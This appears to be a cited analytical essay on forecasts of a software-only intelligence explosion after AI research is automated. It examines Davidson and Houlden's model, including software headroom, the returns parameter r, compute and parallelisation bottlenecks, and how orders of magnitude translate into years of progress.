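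This makes a big difference at the end of a run. In a run with 10.5 OOMs of headroom, a starting r of 2.4 and a p of 0.3, the last doubling takes about 31 times as long as the one before it under the original rule, but only about 1.8 times as long in the variant. A run with barely more than 10 OOMs can now use nearly all its room within a year. Five per cent of draws have between 10 and 10.5 OOMs, so if a third of them went from failing to passing, the ten-year odds would rise by nearly 2 percentage points.

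The odds of three years of progress in a short period hardly changed in this variant, because most runs reach that much progress well before the slow final stretch. The odds of it happening within one year went from 56 to 57 per cent, and the odds of it happening within four months stayed at 41 per cent.

### A gradual start

The other variant begins before ASARA exists. At first, AI adds 10 per cent to the usual pace of software progress, and this boost grows over five years until it reaches the value drawn for f. Davidson and Houlden tie the boost to computing power, which doubles 12 times during those five years and then stops growing. The baseline, by contrast, simulates progress on a fixed stock of chips.

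They adjust two of the input ranges to fit the earlier starting date. The range for r becomes 0.57 to 5.1, with a median of 1.7, because they no longer subtract the decline in returns they expect before ASARA arrives. The range for headroom becomes 9 to 19 OOMs. Most of the additional 3 OOMs come from an Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency improves by about half an OOM per year, and the rest allows for AI speeding up research during the five years.

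The odds of ten years of progress in one year rise from 17 to 32 per cent, while the odds of three years of progress rise only from 56 to 59 per cent. Davidson and Houlden say the takeoff is more dramatic "presumably because we used more aggressive parameter values" for r and headroom. Davidson later commented that the gradual start would slow the takeoff if the inputs stayed the same, which supports this explanation.

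This variant changes both headroom and r, so it doesn't isolate the effect of headroom. The share of draws with at least 10 OOMs of headroom rises from 60 to 90 per cent, and the share with r above 1 rises from 58 to 74 per cent. The share that meets both conditions almost doubles, from 35 to 67 per cent, and so do the odds of ten years of progress in one year. These two increases are similar partly by chance, because the timing of the speed-up also changed. Separating the effects of headroom and r would require running the variant twice more, once with the original range for r and once with the original range for headroom.

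The variant's added headroom comes from measuring the distance to the same limit from an earlier starting point. A limit 11 OOMs above ASARA is 14 OOMs above a system 3 OOMs less efficient than ASARA. Davidson's re-run, by contrast, allowed the limit itself to be further away.

### Removing the limits on returns and headroom

Finnveden's tests with no ceiling and with r at 3.6 both give odds of about 60 per cent for ten years of progress in one year. The results are similar for unrelated reasons, so they don't show that headroom and returns are equally important.

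Without a ceiling, any run that starts with r above 1 keeps accelerating, so it must eventually pass the ten-year test, and it would also pass a 30-year or 100-year test. The odds of passing are therefore roughly the 58 per cent chance that r starts above 1, plus a small contribution from runs with a very high f and an r just below 1.

When r starts at 3.6, progress is so fast that nearly every run uses most of its headroom within a few months. The chance of ten years of progress in one year is then roughly 60 per cent, which is the chance that the headroom is above 10 OOMs. Finnveden got about the same result for a four-month window. Raising r further would barely increase the chance, because the other 40 per cent of runs don't have enough headroom for ten years of progress.

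Each test removes one obstacle and so measures how often the other limits progress. A different range for headroom would change the result of starting r at 3.6 but barely affect the result of deleting the ceiling. If the range were 6 to 22 OOMs, for example, the ten-year odds would be about 75 per cent with r starting at 3.6 and still about 60 per cent with the ceiling deleted.

The tests also differ in how far they push each parameter. One raises r to 3.6, the highest value that Davidson and Houlden consider plausible, while the other removes the ceiling, which makes the headroom infinite, and nobody considers that plausible. A fairer comparison would give every run 16 OOMs of headroom, the top of its range. By the rough calculation above, that raises the ten-year odds from 18 to about 38 per cent, well below the 60 per cent that Finnveden got by raising r.

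The remaining test keeps the ceiling and the range for r, but holds r at its starting value until software hits the limit, where progress stops abruptly. Finnveden got a 33 per cent chance of ten years of progress in one year, close to the 35 per cent chance that a draw has an r above 1 and at least 10 OOMs of headroom. The result is slightly lower because some runs with r just above 1 reach the ceiling before they have gained enough speed.

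Adding a hard limit to a model without one reduces the odds of ten years of progress in one year from about 60 to 33 per cent. Letting r fall steadily as software approaches that limit reduces them further, to 18 per cent. More than a third of the total reduction therefore comes from assuming that returns start to worsen immediately, while software is still many orders of magnitude from its limit.

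## How returns fall as software nears its limit

Nobody has measured how the returns parameter, r, changes as software approaches its limit. Davidson and Houlden's model uses a guess that r declines steadily, in effect along a straight line from its starting value to zero at the limit.

Davidson and Houlden's only evidence for an early decline is that returns diminish faster in most fields than in software, so software may come to resemble the others. That is a reason to expect r to fall, but it doesn't tell us how quickly, or whether the pace is related to the limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the weaker claim that r must eventually drop below 1 because of computational and physical limits, and adds that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

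### Late and early declines

Davidson and Houlden describe two ways the straight line could be wrong. Returns might stay close to their current value until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit. Or they might collapse much earlier, perhaps because many of the later improvements need enormous experiments that a fixed stock of chips can't run.

The table applies these possibilities to the median run, in which r starts at 1.2. It shows how many years of overall progress occur in the first calendar year, calculated one doubling at a time. In the early-collapse case, r falls evenly to zero over the first 4 OOMs, wherever the limit is.

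| How r falls | Headroom of 7 OOMs | Headroom of 10.5 OOMs | Headroom of 14 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| To zero over the first 4 OOMs | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Evenly, to zero at the limit | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Stays at 1.2 until the last OOM | 7.0 | 10.5 | 14.0 |

Doubling the headroom from 7 to 14 OOMs adds nothing in the first case, 1.3 years of progress in the second and 7 years in the third. If r holds until the last OOM, even the median run uses up all its headroom within 11 months. So depending on how r declines, headroom either has no effect on progress in the first year or is the only thing that limits it. The shape of the decline matters much less if r starts below 1. If r starts at 0.6, the first year brings about 1.5 years of progress under the straight line and 1.6 if r never falls.

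A late decline would resemble some familiar growth curves. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that exponential growth often turns out to be the start of an S-curve. He suggests that explosive growth in AI might also follow its equation closely until it nears an upper bound. In the standard S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate is still 90 per cent of its original value at a tenth of the maximum, so almost all the slowing happens in the last OOM. Under the straight line with 11 OOMs of headroom, r would have lost 91 per cent of its starting value by the same point.

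Ord also describes a kind of growth in which the pace rises in proportion to the logarithm of capability. This is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. In the main simulation's terms, r would drift down towards 1 without crossing it, even if software had no limit. Extra headroom would raise the peak pace only in proportion to the number of OOMs, whereas the peak would rise exponentially with that number if r stayed fixed above 1.

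Past data are not yet precise enough to distinguish these shapes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.8 OOMs. If r is 1.7 today and 10 OOMs remain, the straight line implies that r has fallen by a little over a fifth since 2019, from about 2.2. The estimates of r that Chan and colleagues cite are far too uncertain to detect such a change, because the upper ends of their 90 per cent intervals are three to seven times the lower ends.

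Davidson has since given a reason to think that the straight line overestimates future returns. If r is 4 today and the limit is 15 OOMs away, the straight line keeps r above 1 for more than 11 OOMs, but Davidson thinks there is a good chance that r would drop below 1 after only a few OOMs. His reason is that a high r today is evidence about the next few improvements, and 10 OOMs is more than many technologies have gained in their history.

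With p at 0.3, the straight line gives a peak of more than 20,000 times the starting pace. If r instead falls from 4 to 1 over the first 3 OOMs, the peak is about 15 times the starting pace, and moving the limit from 15 to 25 OOMs away does not raise it.

### Running short of compute

Researchers could also run short of another input while software still has plenty of room to improve. The best-known version of this argument, which Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, is about compute for experiments. They note that, of the software fields they have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at a rate of three- to fourfold a year. They take this as evidence that research needs experimental data as well as ideas.

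How soon a shortage of compute would end the explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They say an elasticity this low would end a software-only explosion in less than one OOM, but admit there is no good estimate for AI research.

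They also argued that earlier automation, including AI coding tools, had not dramatically accelerated research. That evidence is less convincing now that METR has found a doubled pace at Anthropic, although Anthropic's compute was also growing.

Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a standard economic formula:

pace of progress = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

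K is compute, L is research labour, and a is the weight on compute. ρ equals 1 − 1/elasticity, so it is below zero when compute and labour are complements. Unlimited labour alone can then raise the pace only to a^(1/ρ) times its current level. If a is 0.5, this maximum is about 6 times the current pace using the manufacturing estimate, and 32 times using a ρ of −0.2. There is no maximum if ρ is zero, as in the main simulation.

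Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but he doubts that they apply to AI research. The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster-thinking ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually find methods that make better use of whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in this way within days.

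He also thinks the implied maximum speeds are too low. He finds a maximum below 10 times the current pace implausible, because an unlimited supply of superb researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failures early and optimise every part of the software. But the maximum depends on a as well as ρ, which weakens this argument. If compute has grown so much faster than research staff that labour is now the scarcer input, a would be lower. With a at 0.25, a ρ of −0.4 would allow a 32-fold speed-up instead of a 6-fold one, so strong bottlenecks are compatible with a believable maximum.

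Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He concludes that compute probably won't block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

Those few OOMs are of research labour, and they pass quickly in the main simulation. In Forethought's chart, values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give clearly different results once labour has grown by about 5 OOMs. ASARA already multiplies labour by 900, or almost 3 OOMs, which leaves about 2. That is fewer than seven doublings, and the simulation fits eight doublings into each OOM of headroom.

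The value of r is proportional to labour's share of the contribution to progress, and that share shrinks as labour grows if ρ is below zero. The next table shows how much progress software makes before r falls to 1, starting from each value of r at ASARA's arrival, when labour is 900 times its old level. The first three rows assume no software limit. These figures don't appear in the published work, and they weight labour and compute equally at today's levels.

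| ρ | Maximum pace | OOMs of acceleration if r starts at 1.2 | If r starts at 2.4 | If r starts at 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 6 times | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 0, with a limit 11 OOMs away | None | 1.8 | 6.4 | 7.9 |

The first row supports Erdil and Barnett's estimate of less than one OOM, though Davidson wrote that he wasn't sure how they had arrived at it. With their elasticity, the acceleration ends within about half an OOM even for the highest r in the assumed range. It also ends early for most of Davidson's range of ρ. At ρ = −0.1, no starting value of r in the table gives more than 3 OOMs of acceleration.

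Progress continues after the acceleration ends, and it can still be fast. In one run, r starts at 2.4, f is 8, p is 0.3 and ρ is −0.2. With no software limit, the run's pace peaks at 1.6 times the starting pace, and it makes 3.8 years of progress in the first year. With ρ at zero and a limit 10.5 OOMs away, the same run makes 9.9 years of progress in that year. A moderate compute shortage would therefore remove most of the ten-year outcomes but leave many of the three-year ones.

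These figures may overstate the bottleneck because they treat one smarter researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. Davidson expects making researchers smarter or faster to run into compute limits less quickly than adding more researchers does. He also argues that experiments are the scarce input, and that doubling an algorithm's efficiency allows twice as many experiments of a given capability on the same chips.

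### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. In their model, the rate at which algorithms improve is proportional to A^φ × F^λ. A is algorithm quality, F is the research effort produced by labour and compute together, and λ is the penalty for crowding. φ measures how past progress affects the next improvement. If φ is above 1, proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better.

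With compute fixed and an elasticity below 1, F can't rise above a certain level however many AI researchers the company runs. Growth then explodes only if φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. If the elasticity is above 1, growth explodes when φ + λ exceeds 1, a much easier condition to meet. If it is exactly 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, λ counts only in proportion to labour's share.

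They estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as wages and chip prices changed between 2014 and 2024. Using raw compute, they got 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace compute. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

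Neither number deserves much weight, because both rest on only 27 observations and some rough data. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much compute on research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption determines the number of frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell below the threshold, to 0.89, when they calculated compute prices differently.

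The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. In the version with frontier experiments, better algorithms don't relieve the compute shortage, because they make the largest models more demanding by the same proportion. But Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers' ability to extrapolate from small experiments to large ones stays constant. If AI researchers keep getting better at this, the shortage eases. Davidson points out that frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments must have fallen over the past decade, yet software progress didn't slow. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, call the evidence on compute mixed and want more data from companies.

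Even if the elasticity is exactly 1, compute could matter more than Davidson and Houlden assume. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute two-thirds of the weight in research, which cuts the returns to labour about threefold, to below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3, to account for experimental compute no longer growing.

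A forecaster who takes these arguments seriously should give less weight to the headroom. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a compute bottleneck ends the acceleration within the first few OOMs, and that none of those runs makes ten years of progress in a year. The chance of ten years of progress in a year would then fall from 18 to 9 per cent. Widening the headroom to 22 OOMs would add about 5 percentage points, compared with about 10 in Davidson's re-run.

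### Time and coordination

Time, like compute, could limit progress. Ord considers how long it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system that replaces it. If that time can't shrink towards zero, progress can't become infinitely fast in a finite time, however large each improvement is. He expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can no longer shorten this cycle. That could happen long before software reaches its limit, since frontier training runs can take three months or more. Developers could get around this for a while by improving a model after its main training run, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

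The research workforce may also grow too large to use productively. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, each doubling of labour raises the pace of progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. In a run that uses all 11 OOMs of headroom, labour doubles 88 times, to about 3 × 10^26 times its starting level. Davidson argues that most of this growth represents more capable researchers and only some of it additional copies.

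Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only so many researchers can work usefully at once, because some experimental steps must happen in order and people or AI systems have to combine the results. Better tools raise this limit. If the tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual forecast holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly than the technology, automation may speed up research once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Historical estimates of r don't distinguish these cases, because past workforces grew slowly enough for the tools to keep up.

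Cunningham and colleagues add shortages of data and human judgement to the list of possible bottlenecks, and stress that acceleration at one moment doesn't imply acceleration forever. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks, they calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9 per cent, and rising. This feedback can grow as AI takes over more research tasks, even while each improvement gets harder to find. The main simulation lacks that source of growth because it starts after full automation.

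Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, said in a 2026 research note for METR that they did not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How headroom affects the starting value of r

The straight line matters before ASARA arrives as well, because Davidson and Houlden use it to lower their median r from 1.7 to 1.2. Their calculation works for any amount of headroom:

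r when ASARA arrives = 1.7 × (1 − 3/D)

D is today's headroom in OOMs, and 3 is the number of OOMs they expect software to gain before ASARA arrives. The table's last column keeps their assumption that the true r could be up to three times higher or lower than the median.

| Headroom today (D) | Headroom when ASARA arrives | Median r when ASARA arrives | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
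| 6 OOMs | 3 OOMs | 0.85 | 43% |
| 9 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 1.13 | 56% |
| 10 OOMs | 7 OOMs | 1.19 | 58% |
| 14 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 1.34 | 63% |
| 19 OOMs | 16 OOMs | 1.43 | 66% |

The median r is below 1 whenever today's headroom is less than about 7.3 OOMs. Someone who thinks software is close to its limit therefore has two reasons to expect a small explosion: there is less room to improve, and progress is more likely to slow down from the start.

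The main simulation draws its inputs independently, so it leaves this connection out. Its inputs are also inconsistent about the distance to the limit. The median headroom of 11 OOMs at ASARA's arrival implies 14 OOMs today, but Davidson and Houlden used 10 to calculate the starting r. Using 14 would raise the median r from 1.2 to 1.34.

Correcting both problems changes the results only slightly. About 20 per cent of the original draws meet Finnveden's two conditions for ten years of progress in one year (at least 11 OOMs of headroom and an r above 1.5). The share rises to about 23 per cent when r is calculated from each draw's own headroom, and most of that increase comes from the higher median. The median r rises only from 1.13 to 1.43 as headroom increases from 6 to 16 OOMs, the assumed range, while the uncertainty around each median spans a factor of nine.

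The assumed shape of the decline has a larger effect. If returns hold steady until the last OOM, the 3 OOMs used before ASARA shouldn't lower r, and the median should stay at 1.7. Finnveden's constant-r test, which put the ten-year odds at 33 per cent, kept the lower median of 1.2. Raising the median to 1.7 would increase the share of draws with r above 1 and at least 10 OOMs of headroom from 35 to about 44 per cent. If returns collapse early, the median should instead be lowered, because some of the collapse would happen before ASARA arrives.

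## How wide the range for headroom should be

A sensitivity test shows only the effect of the values it includes. Davidson and Houlden's range for headroom runs from 6 to 16 OOMs, so their simulation assigns zero probability to a limit 3 or 25 OOMs away. Excluding such values is reasonable only if the evidence supports the range, and some readers found that evidence very thin.

### The dispute over the evidence

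In the LessWrong discussion of the forecast, one commenter complained that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. Davidson and Houlden guess, for example, that fundamentally better learning algorithms could make training 3 to 30 times as efficient as the brain's methods. The commenter asked why the upper figure wasn't 300, or 3 million.

Known physical limits hardly help narrow the range. Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and the Carnot limit caps the efficiency of heat engines. Neither restricts how much a program can learn from a given number of operations. The commenter raised the same problem with other guesses on the list and with the total, and worried that a Monte Carlo simulation would lead readers to assume the inputs were measurements.

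Davidson conceded much of this. He described the guess about learning algorithms as a catch-all for improvements nobody had thought of, and agreed that it was especially ungrounded. He included it because a reviewer pointed out that such improvements might exist, and leaving them out would have biased the estimate downwards. The numbers came from interviews in which he asked people how AI might learn more efficiently than the brain and how large each gain might be. He agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. He didn't see this as a flaw in the model, because uncertainty about the limit does make the size of an explosion uncertain. He also thought a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the estimate.

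But he disagreed that the paper contained no evidence about the size of an explosion, and listed five pieces. One is that r may already be below 1, in which case the explosion won't last long. Another is that 10 OOMs is a huge gain by historical standards, roughly as much as computing hardware has ever achieved, so r could easily fall below 1 along the way. These are good reasons to doubt that an explosion would go very far, but they are about returns, and the simulation already draws r separately. A forecaster who also lowered the headroom because of them would be counting them twice.

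The remaining three do concern the limit. Davidson and Houlden estimated how much less efficiently ASARA learns than a person does. They explained where their numbers came from for some of the gains beyond human learning, but for others they had only the interviewees' guesses, which Davidson called particularly untrustworthy. He still thought the guesses were informative, because the interviews could have turned up no large gains but turned up several. He admitted that this would do little to persuade someone who already thought one of the gains was enormous.

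After this exchange, Davidson promised to add to the paper a warning that guesswork significantly influences the results, a note in the summary table calling the limit "a massive remaining uncertainty", and a statement that some gains could plausibly exceed their upper estimates. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim, but he didn't change the range. He thinks well-known earlier analyses of takeoff, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, rest on no better evidence, which may be true but doesn't help anyone choose a range.

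### Adding up the gains

The estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs beyond human learning starts from seven guesses. A factor of 3 is about half an OOM.

| Possible gain over human learning | Guessed factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for a network the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| Learning only what is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
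| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between AI systems | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 to 14 |

The largest gain also has the most detailed support. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but receives only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, at one per second. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind published in 2022, a language model should be trained on about 20 data points per parameter. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated that, if these laws applied to the brain, a better balance between synapses and data would save 4.5 OOMs of training compute. It is very uncertain whether they do apply, and the estimate also depends on counting a whole second of sight and sound as a single data point.

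Davidson and Houlden originally summed the upper guesses to 12 orders of magnitude, then cut the total to 10. When a commenter pointed out that the guesses add up to 14, Davidson corrected the sum but kept the final figure of 10. The cut therefore grew from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000 without any new argument. So the top of the range is a judgement about what sounds believable, with little support from the list of gains.

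The commenter who found the error didn't think 14 OOMs was so extreme for the limits of arbitrarily powerful technology, and noticed that one of the upper guesses was worded as a minimum. Davidson's re-run used 16 OOMs beyond human learning, which allowed 2 extra OOMs for guesses of this sort. This made ten years of progress in one year noticeably more likely. He called 16 reasonable, though it seemed too high to him.

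The bottom of the range also has problems, though nobody in the discussion pressed him on it. Davidson and Houlden cut the top partly because some gains might overlap, but overlaps would lower the bottom too. Their lowest total also assumes that every item on the list contributes at least a factor of 3. If three of the six smaller gains contributed nothing, the minimum would be 2.5 OOMs instead of 4.

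Adding up all the highest guesses, or all the lowest, makes sense only if the guesses are wrong in the same direction. If each gain is instead equally likely to fall anywhere in its range of OOMs, independently of the others, high values would usually offset low ones. With the 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and human learning included, about 90 per cent of the totals would lie between 10 and 16 OOMs, with an average of 13. (This calculation does not come from the published work.) On that assumption, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range is about right, but the bottom is much too low.

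Shared errors seem more likely, though, because the guesses all came from the same process, and whatever makes one too low could easily make the others too low as well. If they all err together, the range for total headroom is 6 to 20 OOMs. Even this range depends on accepting each guess as given. Raising the upper guess for learning algorithms from 30 to 3 million, as the commenter suggested, would add another 5 OOMs to the top.

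### Comparisons from history and physics

Davidson and Houlden note, as one reason to doubt their own range, that it far exceeds any gain researchers have measured in AI training. They cite Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by about 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and say that Epoch AI found no examples of much bigger gains over any period.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because it measures how little compute developers need to reproduce an old result. Davidson and Houlden's headroom is how much developers could improve a model without using more compute to train it. They expect much less room for savings at a fixed level of ability, since nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute GPT-4 uses for a single step of its output. When a commenter made this point, Davidson agreed that it weakened the argument against a distant limit.

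He suggested that a better measurement would be to train the best model possible today with the compute that GPT-2 or GPT-3 used, then extrapolate from the scaling curves of that period to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it. He knew of no such data. The result would depend on how reliably the old curves extrapolate, because nobody has trained the old designs at anything near the required scale.

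The same commenter offered transistors as a precedent, while admitting that the example was somewhat cherry-picked. Transistor costs fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, which shows that a technology can improve a hundred-million-fold without reaching a limit. But that improvement took 36 years and a rapidly growing industry, whereas the simulated researchers have a fixed stock of chips. Davidson also objected that transistors started out far worse than what evolution had produced, and recalled that even the best chips still use more energy per operation than the brain.

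Davidson then started from the brain, which he estimated performs about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, while Landauer's limit would allow about 3 × 10^19. That leaves roughly 6 OOMs between the brain and the limit, and reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further. Davidson noted that this is less than the 14 OOMs on his list, but only by a factor of about two when counted in OOMs.

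This shows that evolution left a lot of room for improvement in one respect, which makes it more plausible that it did so in others. It doesn't show how much room there is in software. A chip that used a millionth of the energy would still need a program, which might learn well or badly. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) therefore treats Landauer's limit as a limit on chips, which it puts about 6.5 OOMs above current technology, and estimates the room for software separately.

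### The gap between ASARA and human learning

Forethought estimates 9 to 15 OOMs of headroom for software, with a midpoint of about 12, and possibly more because gains outside training efficiency would add to it. Forethought takes the 4 to 10 OOMs beyond human learning directly from Davidson and Houlden, so the estimate isn't independent support for their range of 6 to 16. The only new figure is the gap between AI and human learning, 5 OOMs, which assumes that GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations to train.

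Both estimates of that gap now look rather high. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and Radar Digital reports that some of these set new records. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 operations, so those models used less than 2 OOMs more.

Current AI systems can't automate all AI research, and systems that can may need more training. But if ASARA takes 10^27 operations to train instead of the assumed 10^28, the gap shrinks from 4 OOMs to 3 and the middle of the headroom range falls from 11 to 10. If it takes 10^26, the middle falls to 9. These comparisons assume that an operation on a chip is as useful as one in a brain, which could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

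A better test would therefore widen the range at both ends, such as to 4 to 20 OOMs. The low end would allow for gains that are worthless or overlap, and the high end would allow for the full sum of the guesses. The share of draws with room for ten years of progress would rise only from 60 to 63 per cent, but the share with room for 15 years would rise from 10 to 31 per cent. Another 13 per cent of draws would have less room than the current minimum. Adding a thin tail beyond 20 OOMs would be better still, since the evidence doesn't rule out such values.

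### From orders of magnitude to years

Even people who agree on the headroom in OOMs can disagree about how many years of progress it represents. If software efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, as Davidson and Houlden assume, 11 OOMs would take 22 years.

Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold gain gives about 14 years instead. Epoch put many benchmarks on a single scale, then used data on training compute to separate the effect of better software from that of bigger training runs. It describes the result as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Davidson has also heard rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies.

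The December 2025 LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher figure for how quickly later models match an earlier one with less compute. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Wasteful models are easy to improve on, so the figure may be a poor measure of progress by the most efficient developers.

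| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Years in 6 OOMs | Years in 11 OOMs | Years in 16 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 12 | 22 | 32 |
| 6-fold | 8 | 14 | 21 |
| 10-fold | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 60-fold | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Excluding the 60-fold figure, the number of years varies by a factor of 2 with the choice of rate and by a factor of 2.7 across the headroom range.

Assuming faster past software progress raises the headroom needed to fit ten years of progress into one, but lowers the speed-up needed. If software improves sixfold a year and hardware still contributes 3.2-fold, a year of overall progress is a 19-fold gain in effective compute instead of a tenfold one. Ten years of progress then needs 12.8 OOMs, and only 32 per cent of draws from Davidson and Houlden's range have that much room, down from 60 per cent. But software has to run at only about 16 times its old pace, instead of 20 times.

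Davidson uses invented numbers to show how growing hardware might inflate measured efficiency gains. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match that model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. When the company tests the new methods with only the 10^25 operations it used in 2025, the old methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, so the gain is 2.5 times. Eleven orders of magnitude would represent 21 years of progress at 3.3 times a year and 28 years at 2.5 times a year.

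Compute for experiments has a similar effect. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. Under that formula, a company that tripled its research compute would make progress 64 per cent faster even if its researchers were no better than before.

The pace has changed too. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is measured against a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so it comes on top of the earlier increase.

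Multiplying the two figures suggests that Anthropic is now moving nearly four times as fast as the frontier did before April 2024. The comparison is rough, because one figure covers the best model from any company and the other covers a single company. Davidson and Houlden's ten years of progress would take only about two and a half years at Anthropic's recent pace, so someone who hears "ten years of progress in one year" and pictures ten years at the pace of 2026 will imagine far more progress than they meant.

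It is also getting harder to say how much an OOM of training efficiency adds to capabilities. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss measures how well a model captures the information in text before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capabilities. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. A headroom estimate that covers only pretraining would miss gains like these, and could overstate the value of the gains it does include.

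None of these measurements show where the limit is. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but METR warns that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Strong returns today are some reason to doubt that software is about to hit a ceiling, but we can't use them to tell whether the limit is 10 or 20 OOMs away. Under the simulation's assumption of a steady decline, the next OOM of progress would lower r by 10 per cent if the limit is 10 OOMs away and by 5 per cent if it is 20 OOMs away. Current estimates of r are far too imprecise to detect that difference.

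## What other takeoff models report about limits on software

Davidson and Houlden hold the stock of chips fixed and ask how much progress software can make, so the limit on software directly affects their results. That limit matters less in most other takeoff models, because they let computing power grow too, and in some because they stop once AI reaches a particular level of ability.

### Automation while hardware also grows

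Davidson published an earlier simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, in 2023 while he was at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to 100 per cent, with tasks weighted by how much people earned from them in 2020. AI counts as able to automate a task only if there are also enough chips for it to replace everyone who does that task.

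The distance between those two points is the "effective FLOP gap", where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. It measures how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that can do every cognitive task than to train AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. Developers can close the gap in three ways:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

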